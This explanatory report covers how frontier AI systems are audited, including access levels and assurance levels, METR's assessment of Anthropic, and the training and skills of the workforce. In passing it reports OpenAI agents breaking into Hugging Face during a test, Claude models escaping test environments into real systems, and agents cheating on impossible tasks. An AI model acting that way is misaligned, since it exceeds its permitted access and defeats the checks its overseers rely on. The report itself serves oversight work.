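# Who can audit and oversee frontier AI systems: skills, training and the research workforce

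## What does it mean to audit or oversee a frontier AI system?

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, together with the software it acts through. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a developer sets by training it on text, code and other data. The software adds instructions, filters and tools, such as a web browser or a computer's command line. Familiar examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A handful of companies build these systems, and most of what the public knows about the risks comes from those companies.

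The boundary of the frontier is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose model or system that trails the best by a year or less on a broad set of general tests. It uses ability rather than cost or computing power because ability bears more directly on risk. The paper acknowledges that this rule can miss a specialised model that is dangerous in one field but scores badly on general tests.

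People often use the terms "evaluation", "audit" and "oversight" loosely. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. An audit is a structured check of a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, and it ends in a conclusion that others can rely on. Oversight is the continuing supervision of AI systems and their developers, and it includes audits.

### The terms applied to one claim

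One example is what Anthropic has told the public about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The speed-up matters for safety because risks grow as quickly as the models improve, and Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company published a risk report in August 2026, and outsiders have since examined its account of the speed-up in two very different ways.

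One was an evaluation by METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR tested it on five tasks over ten business days through an API, which lets a program send questions to a model and receive answers. One task was a constrained version of a public contest in training a small language model quickly. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so. Test scores are indirect evidence on both questions. METR called the work preliminary and said it had not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

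For the other check, METR spent about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, analysing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, which is that since October 2025 the models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also read the public and private versions of the August risk report, and judged that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration. Comparing a company's claim with the evidence behind it, as METR did here, is the core of an audit.

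The findings also include a much larger estimate from informal polls and interviews, in which employees who used the most capable internal model said they were around twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. This estimate is based on their impressions of their own work and does not measure the growth of benchmark scores. How much weight to give it is a matter of judgement that no test of the model would settle.

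Even so, the work falls short of a full audit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold also remained unsettled. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the commentator Mowshowitz, thought that it had, but she offered this as her own reading of the report and the policy. Anthropic promised to publish its own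 account of where it stood.

Oversight covers what happens after an audit. Someone has to check whether Anthropic corrects its public account and whether crossing a threshold leads to stronger safeguards, then repeat these checks for the next model.

It also matters who does the checking. A developer that tests its own model carries out a first-party check, even if the testers work in an internal audit department at some distance from the product teams. A bank that tests a model against its own needs before buying it carries out a second-party check. A third party is neither the developer nor its customer. METR is one, though it accepts free use of models (but no payment) from the companies it works with. A third party may still have a stake in the results. OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete directly, have assessed each other's systems, and each formally counted as a third party when it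 did so.

### What a checker can see

The METR example depended largely on access, which the field describes as black-box, gray-box or white-box. With black-box access, a checker can only send a model inputs and study its outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the architecture (the design of the network) and the activations (the internal values the model computes on the way to an answer). Gray-box access falls between the two and can include, for example, the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering.

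Brundage and colleagues add a category called "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, internal documents, logs, and versions of the model without the usual safeguards. A checker with a model's weights could still not know how the company decided to release it. Most of the evidence on Anthropic's acceleration was outside-the-box, namely internal scores and conversations with staff.

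### The audit as Brundage and colleagues define it

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, is the fullest attempt so far to say what an audit of frontier AI companies should be. Its authors come from more than two dozen organisations. Some of these, including METR and Apollo Research, already carry out checks of this kind, so the paper is partly a case for work that its authors' own organisations do.

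By their definition, a frontier AI audit has two parts. A third party rigorously checks whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and evaluates the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts must rest on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Evaluation here includes studying organisations as well as testing models. Each part makes up for gaps in the other. If auditors only verified claims, a company could pass by claiming very little, for instance that it had thought about safety before a release.

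On this view, an auditor should examine the whole company. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor assesses one part correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the rest. An auditor may study the flagship product while a riskier model runs internally. A developer may change a filter or add a tool after the test, so the system in use is no longer the one audited. Components that are safe on their own may be unsafe when combined. A company may also protect its public product well but leave the model weights vulnerable to theft.

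Anthropic's acceleration illustrates the first of these mistakes. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models' scores could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the same rate. The unreleased models' scores rule this out. METR still tests public models, as in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which came out two weeks after the Anthropic assessment. Such tests remain useful, but they cover only the models a company has chosen to release.

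No audit can rule out every error, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they still take on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some reasoning traces and internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–600,000 |
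| AAL-2, moderate | Months; gray-box access, internal safety documents, interviews across departments | Negligence, cherry-picked results, practice that departs from policy | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
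| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The important difference between the levels is that auditors try to detect deception only at AAL-3 and above. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, they look for mistakes and carelessness, and a company determined to fool them would probably succeed. AAL-4 takes its standard from arms control, and its intended uses include verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

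The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. As of January 2026, it rated AAL-1 as achievable immediately, AAL-2 as achievable within months, AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. The paper is slightly inconsistent about whether any audit had yet taken place. It states that frontier AI auditing in its sense does not exist, yet it counts METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's autumn work at Anthropic roughly matched AAL-2 in its length and interviews, but it addressed a few questions about speed and did not cover most of the company's safety practices.

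### Who does the checking

Most checking happens inside the companies. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, internal teams usually test whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, then whether the safeguards are good enough. Outsiders may come in to confirm that work, try different methods, or supply knowledge the company lacks. The internal teams can see far more than anyone else, including unreleased models and the records of how they were trained. But their employer wants to release the product, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on such teams to narrow their scope or sign off early.

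Outside the companies, most specialist evaluators are small non-profits and a few are commercial firms. They tend to divide the field by risk. METR concentrates on what models can do autonomously, Apollo Research on deception, and SecureBio on biological risks, while Gray Swan and Haize Labs try to break safeguards. Most evaluators get black-box access, often for a few weeks at most before a release, but a very few now have much more. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported in October that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture, so even this is not full white-box access.

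Government institutes have tended to get earlier and deeper access to models than the average evaluator. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic promised the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The US center and Britain's AI Security Institute have together tested models before release, and in some pilots the testers saw chains of thought and internal documents. These arrangements were voluntary.

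Academics usually work from the outside, using the same public products as any customer. They don't need permission to start, which makes this kind of research the easiest to expand, but researchers may have to break a product's terms of use to test its security.

Professional audit firms, including accountants, consultancies and penetration testers (people a company hires to break into its own computers), have long experience handling confidential records. Leading AI developers already hire auditors for conventional security certificates. Those auditors review access controls and security procedures, but they have done far less work on risks specific to AI, such as the theft of model weights or attacks that exploit how a model learns.

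These differences reflect a disagreement about how much outsiders should see. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to have "only the minimum information necessary", and wants to protect training data and model weights. Brundage and colleagues want access deep enough to convince a sceptic, with secure rooms, monitored devices and legal penalties to protect secrets. The developers' concern about leaks is legitimate, but under their rule the company being examined usually decides what information is necessary at present.

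Events in 2026 took this argument beyond specialists. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Claude models escaped supposedly sealed test environments and entered other organisations' real systems, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts. The heads of leading AI companies then committed to independent third-party evaluation, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to that of its own staff, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the arrangement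 but argued that it fell short of Altman's promise.

### Competence, access and independence

Outsiders who are promised access to a frontier AI system may still lack the competence to audit it. Competence is the ability to design a sound test, get a model to perform as well as it can, and tell a strong safety argument from a weak one. Guidelines described by Jefferson Public Radio call for experts in subjects ranging from cybersecurity and privacy to mental health. Access is the chance to examine the evidence behind a claim, with enough time and computing power to use it. Independence is the freedom to choose the questions and publish unwelcome answers without losing money or future work.

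An auditor can have skill, access or independence without having all three. A company's own safety team may be highly competent and see nearly everything, yet answer to the people whose claims it is checking. A university researcher may be skilled and independent but able to study only the public product. An accounting firm with strict rules on conflicts of interest may receive every document it asks for and still not know which ones matter.

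The conditions can also conflict. Evaluators have told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Their need for continued access then makes them less independent. Competence can also conflict with independence, because many of the people who know frontier AI best own shares in the companies that build it, and excluding them could leave too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues would let such people work on an audit if they disclose their holdings, but not lead it if they have a direct stake in the company being audited.

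## What training do the people who build frontier models have?

Most of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them, so their training is a rough first guide to what an outside auditor would need. The field grew out of small university groups that specialised in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Companies now have physicists, mathematicians and software engineers doing the same work, and many of them learn machine learning on the job.

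Public evidence about the training of people who build frontier models is patchy. Outsiders have gathered it from the credits on a web page, the author lists of papers, job advertisements and a few sentences in one company's recruiting material. These sources cover different people, so each figure depends on who did the counting and whom they counted.

### From three people in Toronto to a team of 87

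In March 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, a company less than a year old with three staff and no product. The staff were Geoffrey Hinton, a professor of computer science at the University of Toronto, and two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. A few months earlier they had won an international image-recognition contest with a neural network called AlexNet. The right label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The South Korean journalist 이 recounts in *연구실서 빅테크로… 기업에 쏠리는 AI 인재·연산자원* that Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind also wanted the company, and that Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million and chose Google. Google was essentially buying one university laboratory's technique and the people who had invented it.

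DeepMind did something similar the next year, when it hired the seven Oxford researchers who had founded two start-ups. Three of them were professors and kept their Oxford posts. Hinton also stayed on at Toronto. Before ChatGPT, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's research laboratory often let established academics keep a university appointment, at least part-time, and go on teaching graduate students. A university expert on leading models could therefore also be building them.

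By November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the group had become much larger and much less academic. OpenAI's website credited 87 people with contributing to the project. AMiner's *ChatGPT team background research report* (2023) is an early study of their backgrounds. AMiner is a Chinese database of researchers, and its analysts worked with the research arm of Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that builds language models. They looked up each person's job, age, education and previous employer in public sources.

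The team was young, with an average age of 32, and almost entirely technical. AMiner placed 77 of the 87 members in research and development and four in product jobs, and could not find a job title for the other six. It listed a bachelor's degree as the highest qualification for 27 people, a master's for 25 and a doctorate for 28, and found nothing for five. These numbers add up to only 85. The 28 is probably a mistake for 30, which would bring the total to 87 and match AMiner's percentages (33%, 30% and 37%). With either figure, bachelor's, master's and doctoral graduates each made up roughly a third of the people whose education AMiner could trace.

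About 81% of the team had come from other companies, including ten people from Google. Another 11 people had come straight from university as new graduates, and only two or three, about 3% of the team, had left a faculty post. AMiner also found that 22 of the 87 had helped to build Codex, an earlier OpenAI model that writes computer code, so about a quarter of the team had gained part of their relevant training at OpenAI.

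The analysis covers only the people OpenAI chose to credit for one product. It does not record what anyone had studied, so a doctorate in physics and a doctorate in machine learning look the same. It also dates from before companies began to hand research tasks to AI agents. It is still useful as history, because it shows that the mixture of degrees was there from the start of the ChatGPT era.

### What Anthropic tells applicants

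Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, has the clearest statement from a company about its own staff. About half of the technical staff have PhDs, according to the page, and about half had no machine-learning experience before they joined. Some never went to college. Anthropic asks applicants to put any independent research, good blog posts or open-source contributions at the top of their CV. Its technical interviews use live coding, during which candidates may look things up.

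Anthropic's two statements don't show how much the half of its staff with PhDs overlaps with the half who were new to machine learning. The staff with PhDs could all have been new to machine learning, having come from fields such as physics or neuroscience, or they could all have known it already, with the newcomers all being engineers without PhDs. The true overlap is presumably somewhere in between, but outsiders can't tell where. Anthropic gives no date, headcount or definition of "technical staff" or "experience". The page is also a recruitment pitch, and a company that wants more applicants has a reason to stress how open it is to newcomers.

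The statement is informative even if we discount it heavily for these reasons. If roughly half of the technical staff started without machine-learning experience, then people can learn to build frontier models inside a company fairly quickly, since Anthropic was only founded in 2021. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train auditors from other fields. But a new engineer at Anthropic learns from colleagues who have already trained large models, and has access to the company's chips and unreleased models, while an outsider with the same degree has none of these advantages.

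### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

Much more information is available about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model shook stock markets in January 2025, because it publishes papers with very long author lists. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications, for all 223 people credited on the five papers the company had released by February 2025. They found profiles for 211, listing each person's publications, how often these had been cited, and the person's institutions at the time. The profiles contained enough information to reconstruct the careers of 201 people.

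By this measure, 111 of the 201 authors had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions, and all but four had been affiliated with one at some point. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body with a large network of institutes, was the most common, with 53 authors. Another 21 had been at Peking University and 16 at Tsinghua University. Only 49 had ever had an American affiliation, 31 of them for just one year. The most common path among the 49, taken by 19 people, was to start in China, go abroad and return. Seven went from China to the United States and stayed.

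Zegart works at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. In June 2026 it published an update that adds the papers on two newer models, V3.2 and V4 (Hoover Institution, 2026).

| | 2025 study | June 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Chinese affiliations only | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
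| Any American affiliation | 49 | 80 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

The share of authors with purely Chinese careers barely changed while the pool grew by more than half, so DeepSeek can evidently staff a frontier laboratory largely from Chinese universities. In the 2025 data, three quarters of the authors with known careers had no American affiliation. An audit meant to satisfy both the American and Chinese governments would therefore have to bring together people who had mostly trained and worked separately.

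The other numbers in the two columns are not directly comparable, because Hoover's researchers applied a stricter rule for including authors in 2026. The number of authors with no known affiliation also rose from 22 to 85, almost a quarter of the pool. In the first study, the ten authors who had a profile but no recorded institution averaged only 4.4 publications each, and Zegart and Johnston concluded that they were probably junior. If the 85 are similar, the career figures leave out many junior researchers and overstate how experienced the workforce is.

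Citations are also an imperfect measure of training, for different reasons. Zegart and Johnston used them to challenge the popular story that DeepSeek had succeeded with untested young researchers, comparing its authors with the 265 people whom OpenAI listed on the safety document for its o1 model. The comparison only partly supports them. DeepSeek's authors had a slightly higher median h-index (7 against 6), a score that rewards a steady run of cited papers, but the median OpenAI author had more citations (338 against 249). Only DeepSeek's core group, the 31 people who had worked on all five papers, was ahead on both measures. The jump to 681 in the update is even weaker evidence about training because, as Hoover acknowledges, it partly reflects how widely other researchers cited DeepSeek's own papers during 2025.

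The figures for the core group suggest that the underlying records are not very reliable. Anyone who appears on all seven papers must also have appeared on the first five, and both studies put the group at 31, so these should be the same 31 people unless the new inclusion rule changed the definition. Yet in 2025 half of the 28 with known careers had only Chinese affiliations, and a year later the figure was ten out of 31. Some may have gained a foreign affiliation in the meantime, but it seems at least as likely that OpenAlex had changed its records. A catalogue like this can easily confuse people with common names, and one author is listed only as "B. Zhang". The American institutions in the 2025 data include a children's hospital and a fuel-cell manufacturer, which would be unusual affiliations for people who build language models. If some of these affiliations belong to other people, the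 true share of purely Chinese careers is higher than the studies report. The studies could also overstate that share, because someone who took a first degree in London and published nothing there would look as if they had never left China.

Not all of the authors are researchers, either. DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model lists 148 people under research and engineering, 30 under data annotation (labelling or writing examples for a model to learn from) and 17 under business and compliance. Two others had mixed roles. The company's first paper acknowledged 53 annotators, designers and business and compliance staff without making them authors, but 40 of them became authors on later papers. So DeepSeek's author lists grew partly because the company became more generous in giving authorship.

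Both studies show where DeepSeek's people came from, but neither includes anyone's degree or subject, so they don't show how many were physicists.

### Why the work needs physicists, mathematicians and engineers

DeepSeek's papers, whose abstracts Zegart and Johnston reprint, show what the work consists of, which largely explains who gets hired for it. The first paper dealt with scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how well a large model will perform from measurements on smaller ones. DeepSeek's researchers used them to guide the design of a model with 67 billion parameters (weights). Nobody can derive such a formula from first principles with any confidence. Researchers train a series of small models, plot the results, fit a curve and then decide whether to trust it far beyond the range they have measured, with a great deal of money at stake. Physicists have usually spent years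 on this kind of problem, looking for a simple regularity in a system with an enormous number of parts and working out how far the measurements could be wrong. Experience of doing this with a gas applies to neural networks more than one might expect.

Designing the network takes mathematics. A language model keeps a running record of the text it has read, and for long texts this record takes up a lot of expensive memory. For its V2 model, DeepSeek found a way to compress the record into a much smaller set of numbers, and reported a saving of 93.3%. Discarding that much while keeping what matters is largely a problem in linear algebra. More recently, mathematicians have also become useful in training. DeepSeek trained R1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. Mathematics suits this method well because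 a program can often check the answer, but somebody has to supply problems hard enough to be worth practising on.

The scale of the computing also calls for engineering experience. V3 has 671 billion parameters, and its training took 2.788 million hours of processor time. DeepSeek's team reports in the abstract that the run had no irrecoverable setbacks and that they never had to go back to an earlier saved copy. This is an engineering achievement, because thousands of chips must work in step for weeks, some of them will fail, and a small error in how they exchange data can spoil the result without stopping the run. People who have kept a search engine or a payment system running often know more about this than people with a doctorate in machine learning. Researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, whom 이 cites, say that frontier research now takes large organisations of researchers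 and software engineers, as well as computing power and data, and that universities struggle to assemble all of these at once.

Specialists in other sciences have also become useful, sometimes more for their general ability than for their subject knowledge. John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for his work on Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (爱范儿, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Google has since moved most of the original AlphaFold authors to other work. Jumper worked for a time on a team improving the coding ability of Google's models, and later left for Anthropic. Google's head of AI for science replied that the science teams had widened their scope without changing direction.

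### One title for researchers and engineers

The job titles in AMiner's list are a poor guide to formal education. Of the 87 people credited for ChatGPT, 37 were a "member of technical staff", while ten had the words "research scientist" in their title. The members of technical staff included Christina Kim, for whom AMiner found a bachelor's degree, and Katarina Slama, who had a doctorate from Berkeley. Barret Zoph was a research scientist, and AMiner listed only a bachelor's degree for him.

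The vague title fits the way these companies work. At Anthropic, engineers do a lot of research and researchers do a lot of engineering, and every paper the company publishes has engineers among its authors, often as first author. On its careers page, the company advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, because they will do better in the interviews and have just as much say in what the company does. DeepSeek puts research and engineering in one category on its papers.

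Giving researchers and engineers the same title makes practical sense. An idea for a better training method is of little use until someone has made it run on a large system, and if the result disappoints, the cause may be a bad idea or a fault in the code. A person who can investigate both will usually find the cause sooner than a researcher and an engineer who pass the problem back and forth. A common title also avoids a hierarchy in which people with doctorates have the ideas and everyone else carries them out, which would not suit a team where about a third had stopped at a bachelor's degree.

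Outsiders such as regulators cannot tell from a staff list how many people at a company work on safeguards, or how many could judge whether a test was sound. The largest group of staff all have the same title, and only the company knows what each of them does.

### The professors who joined in 2026

Two or three people on the ChatGPT team had come directly from faculty posts. In 2026 companies hired enough professors to attract attention, and hired them from departments that had never had much to do with machine learning. The Atlantic counted more than 80 current and former professors at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to TuttoTech's *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026), which adds that observers consider the figure too low. 爱范儿 calls the count rough. The count includes people who joined in earlier years, so it does not measure hiring in 2026.

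It is also hard to say when a professor has left. 张 reports in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* that Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California joined Google DeepMind in March 2026 on academic leave. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford went to Meta in July, and it was unclear whether he would continue to teach. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects that most of his colleagues who go to AI companies on leave will not come back.

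The companies recruit from somewhat different fields. Anthropic's recruits include an economist from Stanford, a theoretical physicist from the University of Maryland, a philosopher from the University of Texas at Austin and the head of Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer science. OpenAI has hired mathematicians and physicists, including specialists in black holes and string theory. Meta hired at least three computer science professors within a few weeks. Google DeepMind has experts in biology and nuclear fusion, as well as a group of philosophers.

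The physicists and mathematicians fit the account of the work given above, but the economists were hired to study how AI affects society and are not expected to train models. Between May and July, Google and Anthropic hired three leading economics professors, from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia, who all study how AI affects jobs. Their task is to produce research for decision-makers in government and business. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* connects their hiring with public anxiety and a political backlash against the industry.

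The role of philosophers is less clear. Ben Levinstein works on the philosophy of AI and on decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose when it is uncertain, which clearly applies to systems that act on their own. He was on leave at Anthropic when Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026) announced in March that he would give up his tenured post at the University of Illinois. The blogger wondered whether this was the first time a tenured philosopher had left academia for an AI company, and a reader replied that Lisa Miracchi Titus had earlier left the University of Denver for Meta. The post does not say what Levinstein's work at Anthropic involves.

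Anca Dragan of Berkeley said she joined Google DeepMind for the data, computing power and budget that safety research on frontier models requires. If she is right, the companies attract researchers like her partly because some safety questions are very hard to study anywhere else, and the people best able to judge the answers then work for the developers.

### Job advertisements, and why the numbers do not join up

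Researchers make up a small part of the companies' staff and of their recruiting. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined the leading developers' careers pages in early March 2026 for Epoch AI, an organisation that collects data on the industry. Research made up 12% of the open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. The largest category at both was sales and related work, at 31% for Anthropic and 28% for OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year before. OpenAI's 21 vacancies in chip design were 3% of its total, which implies roughly 700 open roles, about 50 of them in research.

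These percentages describe vacancies, which Denain and Hutcheson distinguish from actual staff. Twenty advertisements may mean that a large team is growing or that the team does not exist yet, and one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. Companies are also unlikely to recruit famous professors through their careers pages. Because engineers at Anthropic do a good deal of research, the share of vacancies that involve some research is probably well above 12%. Denain and Hutcheson sorted the jobs by function and give no figures for the degrees that employers asked for.

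The vacancies show some work that other counts can miss. Anthropic was advertising for people to build realistic simulations in which a model can practise long tasks, which takes software skills and some knowledge of the job being simulated. xAI had 27 openings for people to produce and label training data. The other companies rely on the same kind of labour but tend to contract it out or hire less visibly, so someone doing this work might be listed as an author at DeepSeek, employed directly at xAI and employed by a contractor elsewhere.

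*Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers a much larger set of American job advertisements, posted from January 2010 to February 2026. CSET's researchers trained a program to pick out roles that require specialised knowledge and contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems, and to leave out jobs in which people only use AI. These roles are with employers across the whole economy, most of which have never trained a frontier model, so the results describe AI developers in general rather than the people who build frontier models.

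The available figures do not show whether the people who build frontier models have become more likely to hold doctorates. About 37% of the ChatGPT team had doctorates in 2022, according to outsiders who looked up the people credited for that one OpenAI product. Anthropic has said that about half of its technical staff have them, but that figure is rounded and undated, and the company has not defined the group. Both figures could be correct without any change at either company. The studies of DeepSeek's authors contain no data on degrees, and job vacancies describe open positions rather than staff, so neither can help establish a trend.

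Author lists also become less useful over time, because researchers who move permanently from a university to a company write 65% fewer papers a year afterwards, according to *Attention and Money Is All You Need*. Anyone who tracks builders through their publications therefore sees less of them just as they start to build. The DeepSeek studies largely avoid this problem because DeepSeek still publishes, but the same method would work much less well on a secretive company.

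Establishing a trend would require data from the same company every year, using the same definition of technical staff and the same questions about their highest degree, subject and previous experience with machine learning. Companies could compile most of this from their personnel files and publish it without revealing anything about their models.

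## What skills does an audit require?

Auditing a frontier model takes some of the same skills as building one. Someone who has fitted scaling laws or kept a training run going through hardware failures will find the testing side of an audit familiar. But an auditor also has to decide what would count as breaking a safety promise, get useful answers from employees, and write a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. Accountants, social scientists and accident investigators do these things routinely, but model builders seldom do them in their jobs.

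The table lists the steps of an audit and the fields where people most often learn to do them. The matching is rough because many people learn skills outside the field they trained in.

| Step | What the auditor has to do | Where people usually learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting scope and criteria | Turn a safety promise into a statement that evidence can settle | Professional auditing, with help from machine-learning research |
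| Designing tests | Build tasks that measure the danger in question | The domain (such as biology or computer security) and social science |
| Elicitation | Get the model to perform as well as it can | Machine-learning research and software engineering |
| Reading agents' records | Reconstruct what an agent did, and why, from very long logs | Software engineering, computer security and social science |
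| Statistics | Work out how far a result could be wrong | Any science that relies on measurement |
| Inspecting model internals | Interpret the values a model computes on the way to an answer | Machine-learning research |
| Checking security | Judge whether someone could steal or tamper with the model | Computer security |
| Interviewing staff | Find out how the company really works | Social science and professional auditing |
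| Weighing evidence and concluding | Decide what the findings support, and write it down | Professional auditing and safety engineering |

### Deciding what to check

Suppose a company claims that its model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Before anyone can test this claim, the auditor has to decide who the user is (such as a student or a team with a laboratory), what that user could already do with a search engine, and how much extra help would be meaningful. Professional auditors routinely make decisions like this. In accounting, an error is "material" if it is large enough to change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts, and auditors plan their work around that threshold.

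Financial auditors can rely on long-established rules, but Brundage and colleagues find no criteria for frontier AI that are both widely accepted and detailed enough to audit against. Auditors therefore have to write some of the standard themselves, which requires people who know the technology. An accountant might accept "the company tested the model before release" as a criterion, while a machine-learning researcher would ask which version was tested, with which safeguards and how many attempts. Anthropic's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" was still unsettled after METR had spent eleven weeks on the evidence, which suggests that more data can't make up for a vague criterion.

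If the scope is too narrow, a company can formally keep its commitments while serious risks go unexamined. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope when they find something unexpected. They also recommend pre-registration, in which the auditor writes down the questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results. These recommendations conflict somewhat, because an auditor who may change the questions partway through can also change them to suit the answers, perhaps without noticing. Scientists usually deal with this by reporting registered tests separately from unplanned findings, and auditors could do the same.

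### Designing a test

A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes how the Forum's member companies use outside assessors, gives two examples of how a test can fail to do this. Questions about dangerous pathogens may show only that a model knows a lot of microbiology, not that it could guide someone through making a weapon. In cybersecurity, popular "capture the flag" tests require the player to prove a successful break-in by retrieving a hidden piece of data. A good score may reflect skill at solving puzzles more than an ability to attack real systems.

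Spotting the first mistake takes a biologist, and spotting the second takes a security specialist. The biologist knows which laboratory steps most people fail at, and so which questions are worth asking. A machine-learning researcher working alone tends to build tests that are easy to score automatically. But domain knowledge isn't enough either, since many excellent biologists have never had to ask what a test score means. Psychologists and education researchers have argued about that question for decades, and much of the vocabulary of AI testing comes from them. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) distinguishes five types of validity to consider when judging a claim about AI.

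Setting a test's difficulty also takes some skill. A test gives no warning if it is so easy that every model passes, or so hard that every model fails, including ones that could already do harm. Some tasks turn out to be impossible. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be working on a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that an estimated 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs cannot be broken into by the route the task specifies. This was unintentional, and it can be hard to tell in advance whether a weakness in a program is usable. Besides making the score misleading, the impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat.

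### Elicitation, and what a failure proves

Once the test exists, an elicitor has to get the model to perform as well as it can. The elicitor rewrites the instructions, gives the model suitable tools, lets it work for longer, has it try many times, and sometimes trains it further on similar tasks. Most of this work combines machine-learning research with ordinary debugging.

A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can do it, but a model that fails may still have the ability. It may have refused, misread a clumsy instruction, run out of time or struggled with a broken tool. A good elicitor rules out these explanations before concluding that the ability is absent. A weak elicitor reports that it is absent after the first failure, and an outsider can't easily tell that report from a careful one. The errors from weak elicitation therefore make a model look safer than it is.

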